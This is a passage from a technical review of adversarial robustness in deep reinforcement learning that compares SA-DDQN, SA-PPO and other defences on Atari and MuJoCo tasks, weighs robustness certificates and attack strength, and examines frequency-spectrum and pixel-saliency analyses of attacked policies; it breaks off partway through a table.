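Under a small pixel attack, SA-DDQN keeps most of its score, while vanilla DDQN loses almost all of its score. The clean score is unchanged in Pong and falls by about 12% in Freeway. In robot control, both the gain in robustness and the loss in score are less certain, because the measured robustness depends heavily on how strong an attack the evaluators used.

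### Scores on Atari

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang and colleagues attacked their agents using ten steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Each cell below gives the clean score and then the attacked score, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DDQN | 21.0 / -21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
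| DDQN with half its training frames attacked | 10.1 / -21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| SA-DDQN, gradient version | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| SA-DDQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

In BankHeist, with zero as the lowest possible score, the normalised drop is 0.96 for vanilla DDQN, 0.19 for the gradient version and 0.002 for the convex version. The convex version's clean score is 6% below vanilla DDQN's.

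Simply attacking the agent during training works for image classifiers, but it failed in Pong and RoadRunner. In Pong, it halved the agent's score without attacks and gave no protection against them. In RoadRunner, an agent trained this way scored 22,944 without attacks and 14 under attack.

The two versions of SA-DDQN show an apparent trade-off between clean and attacked scores in Freeway, but not in RoadRunner. In Freeway, the gradient version has the better clean score and the convex version has the better attacked score. In RoadRunner, the convex version is better on both, with 44,638 clean and 44,732 attacked, against 34,032 and 20,402 for the gradient version. The convex version's attacked score is higher than its clean score by luck, since single episodes vary by several thousand points. RADIAL's clean score in RoadRunner, 44,495 with its normal margin, is almost the same as the convex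 version's.

These averages are over episodes, not over training runs, so the 6% cost in BankHeist could be partly an accident of training.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one state at a time, so Zhang and colleagues counted the share of actions that had one while their agents played:

- Convex SA-DDQN had certificates for all of its actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.
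- Gradient SA-DDQN had none in any of the four games.

An agent with a rate of zero can still be hard to attack. The gradient version, for example, scored 21 in Pong under attack. The proof relies on calculated bounds, which are usually too loose to prove anything unless training has tightened them, and only the convex version's training does this. In RoadRunner, more than half of the convex agent's actions had no proof, yet even a 50-step attack did not lower its score.

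If every action in an episode is certified, no attack within the budget can change the score. This fits the Freeway result, where the convex agent scored 30 with and without an attack. The guarantee holds for the starting positions tested, and Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can enumerate all possible starting positions.

The argument quickly breaks down when even a few states lack a certificate. If there are $n$ such states and each allows $m$ actions, there may be $m^n$ different episodes to check. (Zhang and colleagues write this as $n^m$, apparently by mistake.) At BankHeist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would contain 16 uncertified ones, and two possible actions at each would give 65,536 episodes. At RoadRunner's rate, there would be 525 uncertified decisions and about $10^{158}$ episodes. Even these counts may be too low, because a changed action can lead to states that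 the agent would not otherwise visit, and the reported rates don't cover those states.

A certificate also doesn't show that the action is good. A Pong agent that never moves its paddle would have a certification rate of 100% and lose nearly every point.

### Did Carlini–Wagner perturbations break the certificates?

In the 2021 comparison of DDQN and SA-DDQN, Korkmaz reports that the Carlini–Wagner attack can overcome the certified defence by changing the agent's top action while keeping every pixel change below the certified bound of 1/255. Korkmaz analysed the resulting perturbations in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway.

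Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the definition of a certificate. A correct proof covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that a stronger search would find. So either the changed actions were in states without certificates, or the proofs or the attack contained an error.

Korkmaz does not say whether the changed actions had certificates, or whether the SA-DDQN agents were the gradient or the convex version. If they were the gradient version, none of their actions had certificates. If they were the convex version, the changed actions could have come from uncertified states, of which RoadRunner has many and BankHeist a few. Freeway is harder to explain, because Zhang and colleagues' convex agent had a certificate for every action in their 50 test episodes. A changed action there would have to come from a state outside those episodes, a differently trained agent,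 or an error.

Korkmaz most likely treated 1/255 as a bound that applies to SA-DDQN everywhere, when it is only the budget for which Zhang and colleagues trained and tested. If so, the result shows that a stronger search can change some of SA-DDQN's actions, which is compatible with the certification rates and does not invalidate any proof. Korkmaz also gives no scores under these perturbations, so the changed actions may have done little harm.

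The question would be fairly easy to settle because Zhang and colleagues released their trained agents. Someone could run the attack on the agents trained with convex relaxation and compute the bound in each state where the action changed. If the action changed in even one certified state, there would be an error in the software or the proof.

### Certifying the reward

A different kind of certificate applies to the reward of a whole episode. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review several such methods and add their own. Most of them use a smoothed policy, which adds random noise to each observation before choosing an action:

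$$\tilde{\pi}(s) = \pi(s + \Delta), \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise blurs the attacker's change. If the attacker shifts an observation by a total of $\epsilon$, summed over all its numbers, the noisy observations before and after the shift still overlap. Their total variation distance is at most

$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the distance is at most 0.20. Suppose that the total reward always lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.9 without an attack. A shift in that one observation then cannot bring the average below about 0.7. Results from earlier work extend this kind of argument to an attacker who spreads the budget over an episode, and Li and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to get the bound. They estimate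 the averages by simulation, so their guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

The budget is much stricter than it looks because it covers the whole episode. In Pong, changing all 28,224 inputs by 1/255 at a single decision is a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{28{,}224}/255 = 0.66$. Squared distances add up across decisions, so a total budget of 1 allows only two such changes. An SA-DDQN certificate allows this change at every decision but guarantees only the action.

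Li and colleagues computed their bounds for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and a machine-maintenance problem, all far smaller than an Atari game. They compared ordinary training with risk-averse training, which gives up some average reward to make the reward less variable. Moderately risk-averse agents generally had higher guaranteed rewards, especially at large budgets. Very risk-averse agents did worse than moderately risk-averse ones.

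In the maintenance problem, for example, the agent sees a noisy measure of wear and decides whether to repair a machine, at a cost of 2, or wait and risk a breakdown, at a cost of 5. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so an error in the reading is less likely to make it miss a failing machine. If it repairs much too early, the needless repairs cost more than the protection saves. The agent gives up some clean score for robustness, although its training involves no adversary.

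### Scores in robot control

In the MuJoCo physics simulator, agents control robots such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and Humanoid, which has a full body. The actions are continuous forces, so a certificate can only bound how much an action changes. Deriving a bound on reward from that is hard, so the evidence for robustness comes from attacks.

Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two, measured on normalised sensor readings. Each cell gives the clean score and the lowest score under five attacks.

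| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO with half its training steps attacked | 174 / 42 | -11 / -12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO, noisy gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

SA-PPO's clean scores are mostly higher than vanilla PPO's, by more than 20% in Humanoid. A weak baseline does not seem to explain this, because Zhang and colleagues retuned vanilla PPO until it scored about 5,000 in Humanoid, up from only about 2,000 with the published settings. They also trained at least 15 agents of each kind per robot, and SA-PPO's scores under attack had a higher median and higher upper and lower quartiles.

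With DDPG, the other continuous-control method they tested, the clean score rose in two tasks, held steady in one and fell in two. The convex SA version raised it from 1,487 to 2,254 in Ant and from 1,870 to 4,540 in Walker2d. It fell from 3,302 to 3,128 in Hopper and from -4.37 to -5.24 in Reacher. The score under attack improved in all five tasks.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. One common attack on PPO searches for an observation that the agent's own value network rates low. It hardly affected the vanilla Walker2d agent, which still scored 4,589. This is a poor way to find harmful perturbations, because an observation can be rated low without making the agent act badly.

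In Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker instead runs the finished agent and uses its play to train a new network that estimates the value of each action. The attacker then searches for an observation that makes the agent choose a low-valued action. This reduced the same Walker2d agent's score to 914. Testing with only the weaker attack would have made vanilla PPO look robust.

### How many attackers does an evaluation need?

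Even Robust Sarsa falls short of an attacker that plans ahead. Nakanishi and colleagues consider the 2020 SA methods not robust enough against stronger attacks, and attribute this to the lack of a practical attacker that considers long-term reward. Later evaluations added attackers trained with reinforcement learning. These attackers have their own settings to tune, such as learning rates, and a badly tuned one can make an agent look more robust than it is.

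Andam and colleagues measured this effect in 2026. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each with PA-AD, the learned attacker behind PA-ATLA, under 432 different settings. For each defence they listed the 5% of settings that gave the strongest attacks, about 22. These lists overlapped little, so the settings that worked best against one agent were often poor choices against another. An evaluator who tunes the attacker on one defence and reuses it on the rest will tend to overestimate how robust the rest are.

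The main comparison used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Of these, 1,296 were PA-AD attackers, 600 were SA-RL attackers (the kind that ATLA trains against) and 432 were Robust Sarsa attackers. The totals count each of 776 distinct settings three times, once per random seed. The attacks on the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. A random search that used less compute, trying up to 56 Robust Sarsa settings, never found a stronger attack on PA-ATLA than the full search did.

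All agents used PPO and trained for 2 million steps. The table gives the clean score and the score under the strongest attacker, with the budgets in the headings.

| Method | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
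| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / -89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR-RL and ATLA have two of the three highest clean scores and the two lowest attacked scores. Advis has the best attacked score on every robot, but on Hopper its clean score is 27% below SA-PPO's. RADIAL loses under 1% of its score on HalfCheetah and about three quarters on Hopper, so a method's result on one robot is a poor guide to its result on another. The comparison has no vanilla PPO agent, so it ranks the defences but doesn't show how much any of them lowers the clean score.

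Advis is Andam and colleagues' own method, and its lead is less secure than it looks in the table. On HalfCheetah it beats RADIAL by 83 points, with standard deviations of 729 and 533. On Walker2d, Advis does better against the strongest 2% of attackers, but SA-PPO does better when the average includes more of them. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's training settings using the same attackers that produced the final scores, which probably inflates every method's scores somewhat.

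The low scores for ATLA and WocaR-RL might understate how well the published versions perform, because Andam and colleagues reimplemented each method and tested it separately, whereas earlier work often added an SA penalty to the others. However, they also found an error in the original SA code that made the noise in the gradient search too small early in training, so the search barely moved away from the clean observation. Later projects copied the error, so some older results may come from a weaker penalty than the one described in the papers.

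SA-PPO looks much less robust on Walker2d than it did in the 2020 results. Its worst score fell from above 2,000 to 401 with the same budget. Stronger attackers probably explain part of the drop, but the code, the simulator version and the trained agents also changed.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues proved that there is not always a policy that is best in every state under attack. Their example has three states and two actions, and the attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. In state 1, action 2 earns a point and leads to state 2. Action 1 earns a point in states 2 and 3 and moves the agent from one to the other. All other choices earn nothing.

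With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without an attacker is worth 100 from every state. Under attack it is worth 0, because the attacker can always show the agent a state that makes it choose the wrong action. Choosing at random is worth 50 with or without the attacker. Always choosing action 1 is worth 100 from states 2 and 3, but 0 from state 1, where the agent stays stuck.

No policy can combine the advantages of these last two, so better training would not remove the trade-off between robustness and score. To be sure of 100 from state 2, the agent must choose action 1 whatever it sees, and then it can never leave state 1.

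*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) and its follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), take a more optimistic position. On their account, the ordinary best policy can also be the best policy under attack, and vanilla agents are fragile because training makes the wrong kind of error small. Training reduces the Bellman error, the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and

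$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. It reduces this error on average, and a small average can hide large errors in rare states.

The 2024 paper makes this precise with a state that is a single number. Suppose that the Q-values are wrong by about $h$ on an interval of width $w$ and correct elsewhere. Then

$$\|\mathcal{T}Q - Q\|_q \le 3h\,w^{1/q}, \qquad \|Q - Q^*\|_p \ge h\,(w/2)^{1/p},$$

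where $Q^*$ gives the true best values and a larger $p$ or $q$ puts more weight on the largest errors. With $h = 1$, $w = 0.0001$, $q = 1$ and $p = 2$, the Bellman error is at most 0.0003, but the Q-values are at least 0.007 away from the truth. At $p = \infty$, which counts only the largest error, the distance is at least 1 however narrow the interval is.

Those narrow intervals are enough for an attacker. Suppose the agent ranks the wrong action highest only in intervals 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.02 apart along the line. These cover only 0.5% of states, but an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can reach one from every state. Making the largest error small would remove the intervals. In an example from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, the states that an attacker can still exploit then shrink to a strip about $2\epsilon$ wide, plus a little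 for the remaining error. This is the expected width around a point where the best action switches, since an observation can be off by $\epsilon$ in either direction.

The optimistic position assumes that an attacker, within the budget, can almost never make one state look like another that calls for a different action. Zhang and colleagues' example violates this assumption completely, so the two theoretical results are compatible. The practical question is which tasks and budgets satisfy the assumption.

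In Atari, a good enough network could very probably ignore perturbations of 1/255 without losing score. When the ball in Pong moves by one pixel, some inputs change by much more than 1/255, so an altered frame still shows where the ball really is. Convex SA-DDQN does ignore the perturbation in Pong, with a perfect score and a certificate for every action. The four points it loses in Freeway more likely come from the penalty, the loose bounds or the limited network than from the game itself.

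The assumption is harder to defend in robot control, because two joint angles that differ by 0.05 are both real positions, and the best force usually changes a little between them. Using the same force for both will often barely lower the score, since a slightly wrong force is nearly as good as the right one. But if the error can be larger than the room on either side of Nakanishi and colleagues' narrow bridge, the agent has to take the longer route, and it loses time whenever the weather is clear.

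Some loss of clean score is therefore probably unavoidable in control tasks once the budget is large enough, but the measured scores don't show how large that loss is. The results on HalfCheetah and Walker2d look like a trade-off, but SA-PPO has the highest clean score and the second-highest attacked score on Hopper, and it beat vanilla PPO on both scores in Humanoid. As long as better training can still raise both scores, the drop in any one agent's clean score is a poor estimate of the loss that robustness requires.

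## Which spatial frequencies can still change the policy's actions?

SA-DDQN resists most perturbations within the budget, but a strong search still finds some that change its action. In 2021, Korkmaz found that these perturbations consist more of broad, smooth patterns and less of fine detail than those that work on vanilla DDQN. The measurement is useful, but it doesn't establish Korkmaz's interpretation that adversarial training makes a policy more sensitive to broad patterns.

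### Broad gradients and fine checkerboards

Spatial frequency is how often the brightness rises and falls across an image. A frame that gets steadily brighter from left to right consists mostly of low frequencies. A checkerboard with one-pixel squares has the highest frequency the image can hold. For a frame 84 pixels wide, that is 42 cycles, because each cycle needs one light and one dark pixel.

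The two-dimensional Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. For a perturbation $\eta$ of one 84 × 84 frame, it is

$$\mathcal{F}(u,v) = \frac{1}{84^2} \sum_{x=0}^{83} \sum_{y=0}^{83} \eta(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}(ux + vy)/84},$$

where $u$ is the number of cycles across the frame, $v$ is the number of cycles down it, and $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. The sum multiplies the perturbation by a wave, pixel by pixel. If the two rise and fall together, the products add up and $|\mathcal{F}(u,v)|$ is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel out.

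Korkmaz reduces this grid of numbers to a single curve, the total energy at each maximum spatial frequency $f$:

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max(|u|,|v|) = f} |\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2.$$

A wave with three cycles across and ten down counts towards $\mathcal{E}(10)$. (The 2021 paper defines $\mathcal{E}(f)$ in words. Korkmaz wrote out the formula in 2023 without the absolute values, but they are needed if $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 83, because 83 cycles sampled at 84 pixels look the same as one cycle.)

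Brightening every pixel by 1/255 puts all the perturbation's energy at $f = 0$. A checkerboard that alternately adds and subtracts 1/255 puts it all at $f = 42$. Both perturbations use the full budget and have the same total energy, so the budget allows as much energy at one frequency as at the other.

The sum of $\mathcal{E}(f)$ over all frequencies is the average squared change per pixel, so the height of the curve depends on the size of the perturbation, and only its shape shows which frequencies dominate. That shape needs to be compared with the curve for noise that has equal energy in every wave. Because there are $8f$ waves at each $f$ from 1 to 41, this noise has ten times as much energy at $f = 30$ as at $f = 3$.

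### The perturbations that still work on SA-DDQN

Korkmaz computed the Fourier transform of each Carlini–Wagner perturbation for DDQN and SA-DDQN on RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, then averaged $\mathcal{E}(f)$ for each policy. Every perturbation was below 1/255 per pixel.

In all three games, the energy lay at lower frequencies for SA-DDQN than for DDQN. Korkmaz shows this with example spectra and averaged curves but does not quantify the shift. Two workshop versions, *Adversarially Trained Neural Policies in the Fourier Domain* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in the Frequency Domain*, have almost the same abstract as the full paper, so they appear to be earlier and later presentations of the same study, not replications.

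The limit of 1/255 may bias the comparison. It probably excludes few states for vanilla DDQN, since small attacks nearly always work on it. For SA-DDQN, it keeps only the states where the defence failed. If Korkmaz used the convex version, these could be a small minority, since Zhang and colleagues' convex agents had certificates for nearly all of their actions in BankHeist and Freeway. The averaged curves may therefore compare typical states for vanilla DDQN with unusually vulnerable states for SA-DDQN. Searching the same states for both policies, with no upper limit on the perturbation, would avoid this.

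### Does the shape of a perturbation show what the policy is sensitive to?

The spectrum shows the mix of frequencies in the smallest perturbation that changes the policy's actions. It does not measure sensitivity to low frequencies, which is how much a low-frequency perturbation of a given size affects the policy.

A simplified policy makes the difference clear. Suppose its top action leads by 1, and that a low-frequency wave of strength $x$ together with a high-frequency wave of strength $y$ reduces the lead by $ax + by$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the policy's sensitivities. The shortest perturbation that removes the lead mixes the two waves in the ratio $a : b$ and has length $1/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Here are a vanilla policy and two possible robust ones:

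| Policy | $a$ (low) | $b$ (high) | Share of energy at low frequency | Length | Length using the low frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Robust A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 96% | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| Robust B | 2 | 0.4 | 96% | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The minimal perturbations for the two robust policies show a large shift towards low frequencies and have exactly the same shape, differing only in length. Robust A is half as sensitive to the low frequency as the vanilla policy, while robust B is twice as sensitive.

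Korkmaz doesn't report the perturbations' lengths, the number of states, or the share of states in which the search succeeded in the text. We can't infer much about the lengths from the limit of 1/255, because a perturbation can be just below it or far below it. Summing the averaged curves $\mathcal{E}(f)$ over frequency gives the average squared length, but Korkmaz uses the curves only to compare frequencies. Even this average would be hard to interpret without the success rate, because states where the search failed against SA-DDQN don't contribute to it.

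The paper is also inconsistent, since its abstract describes the shift as "indicating a higher sensitivity" to low-frequency perturbations while the main text says only that the policies "may be more sensitive". The cautious wording is closer to the evidence, which fits either of the robust policies in the table.

In states where the convex version has a certificate, no perturbation within the budget can change the action, whatever its frequency. If the policy is more sensitive to low frequencies, that would have to show up in states without a certificate or with perturbations larger than the budget.

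### The same shift in image classifiers

Korkmaz's result resembles an earlier one in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which used projected gradient descent to attack classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The successful perturbations had their energy spread across all frequencies for a vanilla classifier, but mostly at low frequencies, as in natural photographs, for an adversarially trained one. Yin and colleagues warned that such spectra depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation, so a spectrum from one attack may not describe every perturbation that would work.

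They also ran the kind of test that is missing for policies, adding a single Fourier wave of fixed size to each image and measuring the error rate at each frequency. The vanilla classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained classifier did much better at high frequencies but somewhat worse at the very lowest. When random noise was confined to a narrow band around zero frequency, the vanilla classifier's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

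That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the vanilla classifier was already more accurate. It misclassified 3.7% of clean images, against 12.7% for the adversarially trained classifier, so its error rate was less than half even with no noise. Measuring the loss from each classifier's own clean accuracy gives a mixed picture for alterations that Yin and colleagues class as low-frequency or that change the image broadly:

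| Alteration | Accuracy lost, vanilla (points) | Accuracy lost, adversarial (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 6.3 | 14.6 |

Adversarial training clearly made the classifier more vulnerable to fog. When brightness or contrast was altered, the adversarially trained classifier was less accurate than the vanilla one, but the alteration reduced its accuracy less than it reduced the vanilla classifier's.

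Frequency alone doesn't explain the fog result either. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The classifier became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog has a structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks. A policy's response to low-frequency waves may therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to a real change in lighting.

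### Measuring each frequency band separately

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the quantity in the last column of the policy table. For each frequency band, they recorded the length of the smallest perturbation within that band that changed the classifier's answer. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, images from CIFAR-10, and larger photographs from ImageNet.

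Fooling adversarially trained classifiers took considerably larger perturbations than fooling vanilla ones, and the increase was greatest at high frequencies. Robust A shows the same pattern. High-frequency perturbations lose most of their effect, so the smallest perturbations that still work are low-frequency ones, even though low-frequency attacks have also become harder.

The result seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding at the lowest frequencies, but the tests differ. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues looked for the smallest harmful perturbation in each band, whereas Yin and colleagues used random noise of a fixed, very large size. In the narrow-band test, the noise in each colour channel had a Euclidean length of 8 over 1,024 pixels, which is a typical change of 0.25 per pixel, or about 64 times 1/255. An adversarially trained network could well resist small low-frequency perturbations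 better than a vanilla network but cope worse with large ones.

Attacks on ImageNet classifiers suggest a third possibility. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted perturbations to the lowest 18% of frequency components. With a budget of 16/255, adversarially trained classifiers were about as vulnerable to these perturbations as undefended classifiers, although adversarial training made them much more resistant to unrestricted attacks. In the terms of the policy table, $b$ fell and $a$ stayed at about 1. Sharma and colleagues noted that the perturbations were visible at this budget, which is 16 times the budget in the Atari experiments.

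Whether adversarial training moves the weakness from high to low frequencies also depends on the image dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers one frequency at a time and found this shift only on CIFAR-10, where high-frequency attacks worked best on normally trained classifiers and low-frequency attacks worked best on adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, normally trained classifiers were already most vulnerable towards the low frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum. Later work on classifiers, such as *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024), still treats a low-frequency bias from adversarial training as an established problem.

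An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues helps explain why the dataset matters. They swapped the low and high frequencies in every MNIST and ImageNet image and trained new classifiers on the swapped images. The bands in which small perturbations worked largely swapped too, so the pattern came mainly from which frequencies held the useful information, and not just from the network's design. Atari frames show small, sharp-edged objects on plain backgrounds and are not much like CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images, so results from photographs are a weak basis for predicting which frequencies matter to a policy.

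Low-frequency perturbations can also appear without adversarial training. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) tracked ordinary image classifiers during training and found that their adversarial perturbations started out larger and lower in frequency, then became smaller and higher in frequency. If policies learn similarly, part of the difference between DDQN and SA-DDQN could arise because the penalty slows the learning of fine detail. Comparing the two policies at several points in training would test this.

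### Later frequency analyses of policies

In 2023, Korkmaz went further and argued that training only against high-frequency disturbances makes a policy more vulnerable to disturbances in other frequency bands. Korkmaz used this to explain why adversarially trained policies fail under some natural changes. The supporting evidence is spectra of altered observations from BankHeist and Riverraid, in which, for example, the Carlini–Wagner attack adds high-frequency energy and compression artefacts remove it.

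These spectra describe the disturbances, not the policy's response to them. They come from the whole altered frame, so they mix the attacker's change with the game image. SA-DDQN's penalty covers every perturbation within the budget, whatever its frequency. SA-DDQN fails under some brightness changes that vanilla DDQN tolerates, but those changes exceed the budget, so the cause could be their size rather than their frequency.

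*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also by Korkmaz, doesn't show the same shift. It takes the Fourier transform of a single direction to which the policy is sensitive across many states, and finds that under SA-DDQN the larger values are spread more evenly across frequencies rather than shifted to low ones. The two measurements can both be right, because the direction comes from gradients at clean observations and the minimal perturbations come from a search that ends where the action changes. Still, the evidence for a low-frequency shift in policies comes from the 2021 experiment, which no independent group appears to have repeated.

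The band-by-band search that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran on classifiers would answer the question for policies. Using the same game states for each policy, researchers would look for the smallest perturbation in each frequency band that changes the policy's action, and report its size and how often the search succeeded. If the low-frequency perturbations were smaller for SA-DDQN than for DDQN, Korkmaz's interpretation would be right. If SA-DDQN's perturbations were larger in every band, the shift would only show that high-frequency attacks had become harder by a greater factor.

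## Which pixels does the policy depend on?

Setting a single pixel to black can change a vanilla DDQN policy's action at more than a thousand screen positions, but at far fewer for SA-DDQN. Korkmaz measured this in the 2021 paper that also contains the Fourier spectra, and concluded that adversarial training removes sensitivity to some non-robust features but creates sensitivity to new ones. The number of such positions is much smaller for SA-DDQN in all four games tested, but this is weak evidence about which features the policies use.

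### KMAP and HMAP

A saliency map shows how much each part of an image matters to a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for Atari agents by blurring one small area at a time and recording how much the policy's output changed. Korkmaz's KMAP sets one pixel at a time to zero and records a value only if the action changes:

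$$\mathcal{K}(i,j) = Q(s, a^*) - Q\big(s, \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s), a)\big).$$

$Z_{i,j}(s)$ is the observation $s$ with pixel $(i,j)$ set to zero, and $a^*$ is the top action on the original observation. Suppose $a^*$ is "left", with a Q-value of 5.0, and "right" has 4.6. Setting one pixel to zero lowers left to 4.7 and raises right to 4.9, so the policy now selects right. The KMAP entry for that pixel is the difference between the two actions' original Q-values, $5.0 - 4.6 = 0.4$. If left had fallen to 4.7 and right had stayed at 4.6, the entry would be zero because left would still be the top action, even though its lead had shrunk by three quarters.

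Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is. A pixel could therefore change every Q-value equally without affecting which action the agent chooses. KMAP avoids this common difficulty by taking both Q-values from the original observation. It gives such a pixel a zero, and where the action does change, the subtraction cancels the value of the state.

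Korkmaz's pseudocode adds each entry to a running total, so the maps appear to be sums over many states. Korkmaz does not report how many states were used or whether they were the same for both policies. The observation contains four frames, and it is unclear whether the method sets a pixel to zero in one frame or in all four.

HMAP, Korkmaz's second method, converts the Q-values into action probabilities $\pi$ with a softmax and compares the probabilities before and after the change:

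$$\mathcal{H}(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a) \log \pi(Z_{i,j}(s), a).$$

This quantity, the cross-entropy, is above zero even when the pixel has no effect. With two actions valued at 5.0 and 4.6 and a softmax temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. A pixel that changes nothing gets an entry of 0.67, and a pixel that swaps the two Q-values gets 0.75. Every pixel's entry therefore includes the same high baseline, which hides most of the differences between pixels. Subtracting the baseline would leave the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for the first pixel and 0.08 for the second.

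### Where the sensitive pixels are

Korkmaz describes the KMAP results for three games:

- **RoadRunner.** The vanilla policy's sensitive pixels lie in several rows, in a part of the screen that the agent cannot enter. For SA-DDQN, they lie along a column elsewhere.
- **BankHeist.** Both maps have a similar patch of five by three pixels, which Korkmaz links to the fuel gauge. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out.
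- **Freeway.** The vanilla policy's sensitive pixels are in the area where the agent moves. SA-DDQN's form a regular grid.

From these maps, Korkmaz hypothesises that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerability from the features relevant to good play. Only Freeway clearly fits this. In RoadRunner, the vanilla policy is already sensitive to an area that the agent never visits, so the separation, if that is what it is, did not come from adversarial training. In BankHeist, a fuel gauge is something that a good player should watch. (The two BankHeist patches don't share any pixels. They are three pixels apart in one direction and six in the other, so the match is between similar patterns, not identical inputs.)

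An area that the agent can't enter may also contain useful information. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) reports that a standard feedforward agent was sensitive to the score display as well as to the area just in front of the player. A score can indicate how far the game has progressed. Korkmaz doesn't identify what appears in the sensitive rows in RoadRunner, so they could be irrelevant or could contain a status bar.

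The grid in Freeway might come from the network's design. The first layer of the standard Atari network moves an 8 × 8 filter across the screen in steps of four pixels, so pixels four apart occupy the same place in the filter and can have similar effects. Huber and colleagues tested saliency methods on four Atari games, partly by checking whether the maps depend on the agent's learned weights. The same check would help here, because we could learn little about what SA-DDQN had learned from a grid that also appeared with random weights.

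### How many pixels matter?

Korkmaz also measured how concentrated each map is, using the ratio of two norms:

$$S(\mathcal{K}) = \frac{\|\mathcal{K}\|_1}{\|\mathcal{K}\|_2} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |\mathcal{K}(i,j)|}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \mathcal{K}(i,j)^2}}.$$

A smaller ratio means a sparser map. The square of this ratio is easier to interpret. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) describes it as the "effective" number of entries. If $k$ pixels have equal non-zero values and the rest are zero, the squared ratio is exactly $k$. If the non-zero values are unequal, it is below the number of non-zero pixels. Multiplying the map by a non-zero constant does not change the squared ratio.

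An 84 × 84 map has 7,056 pixels, so the largest possible ratio is $\sqrt{7{,}056} = 84$, for a map with the same value everywhere. The KMAP ratios and the pixel counts that follow from them are:

| Game | Ratio, DDQN | Ratio, SA-DDQN | Effective pixels, DDQN | Effective pixels, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
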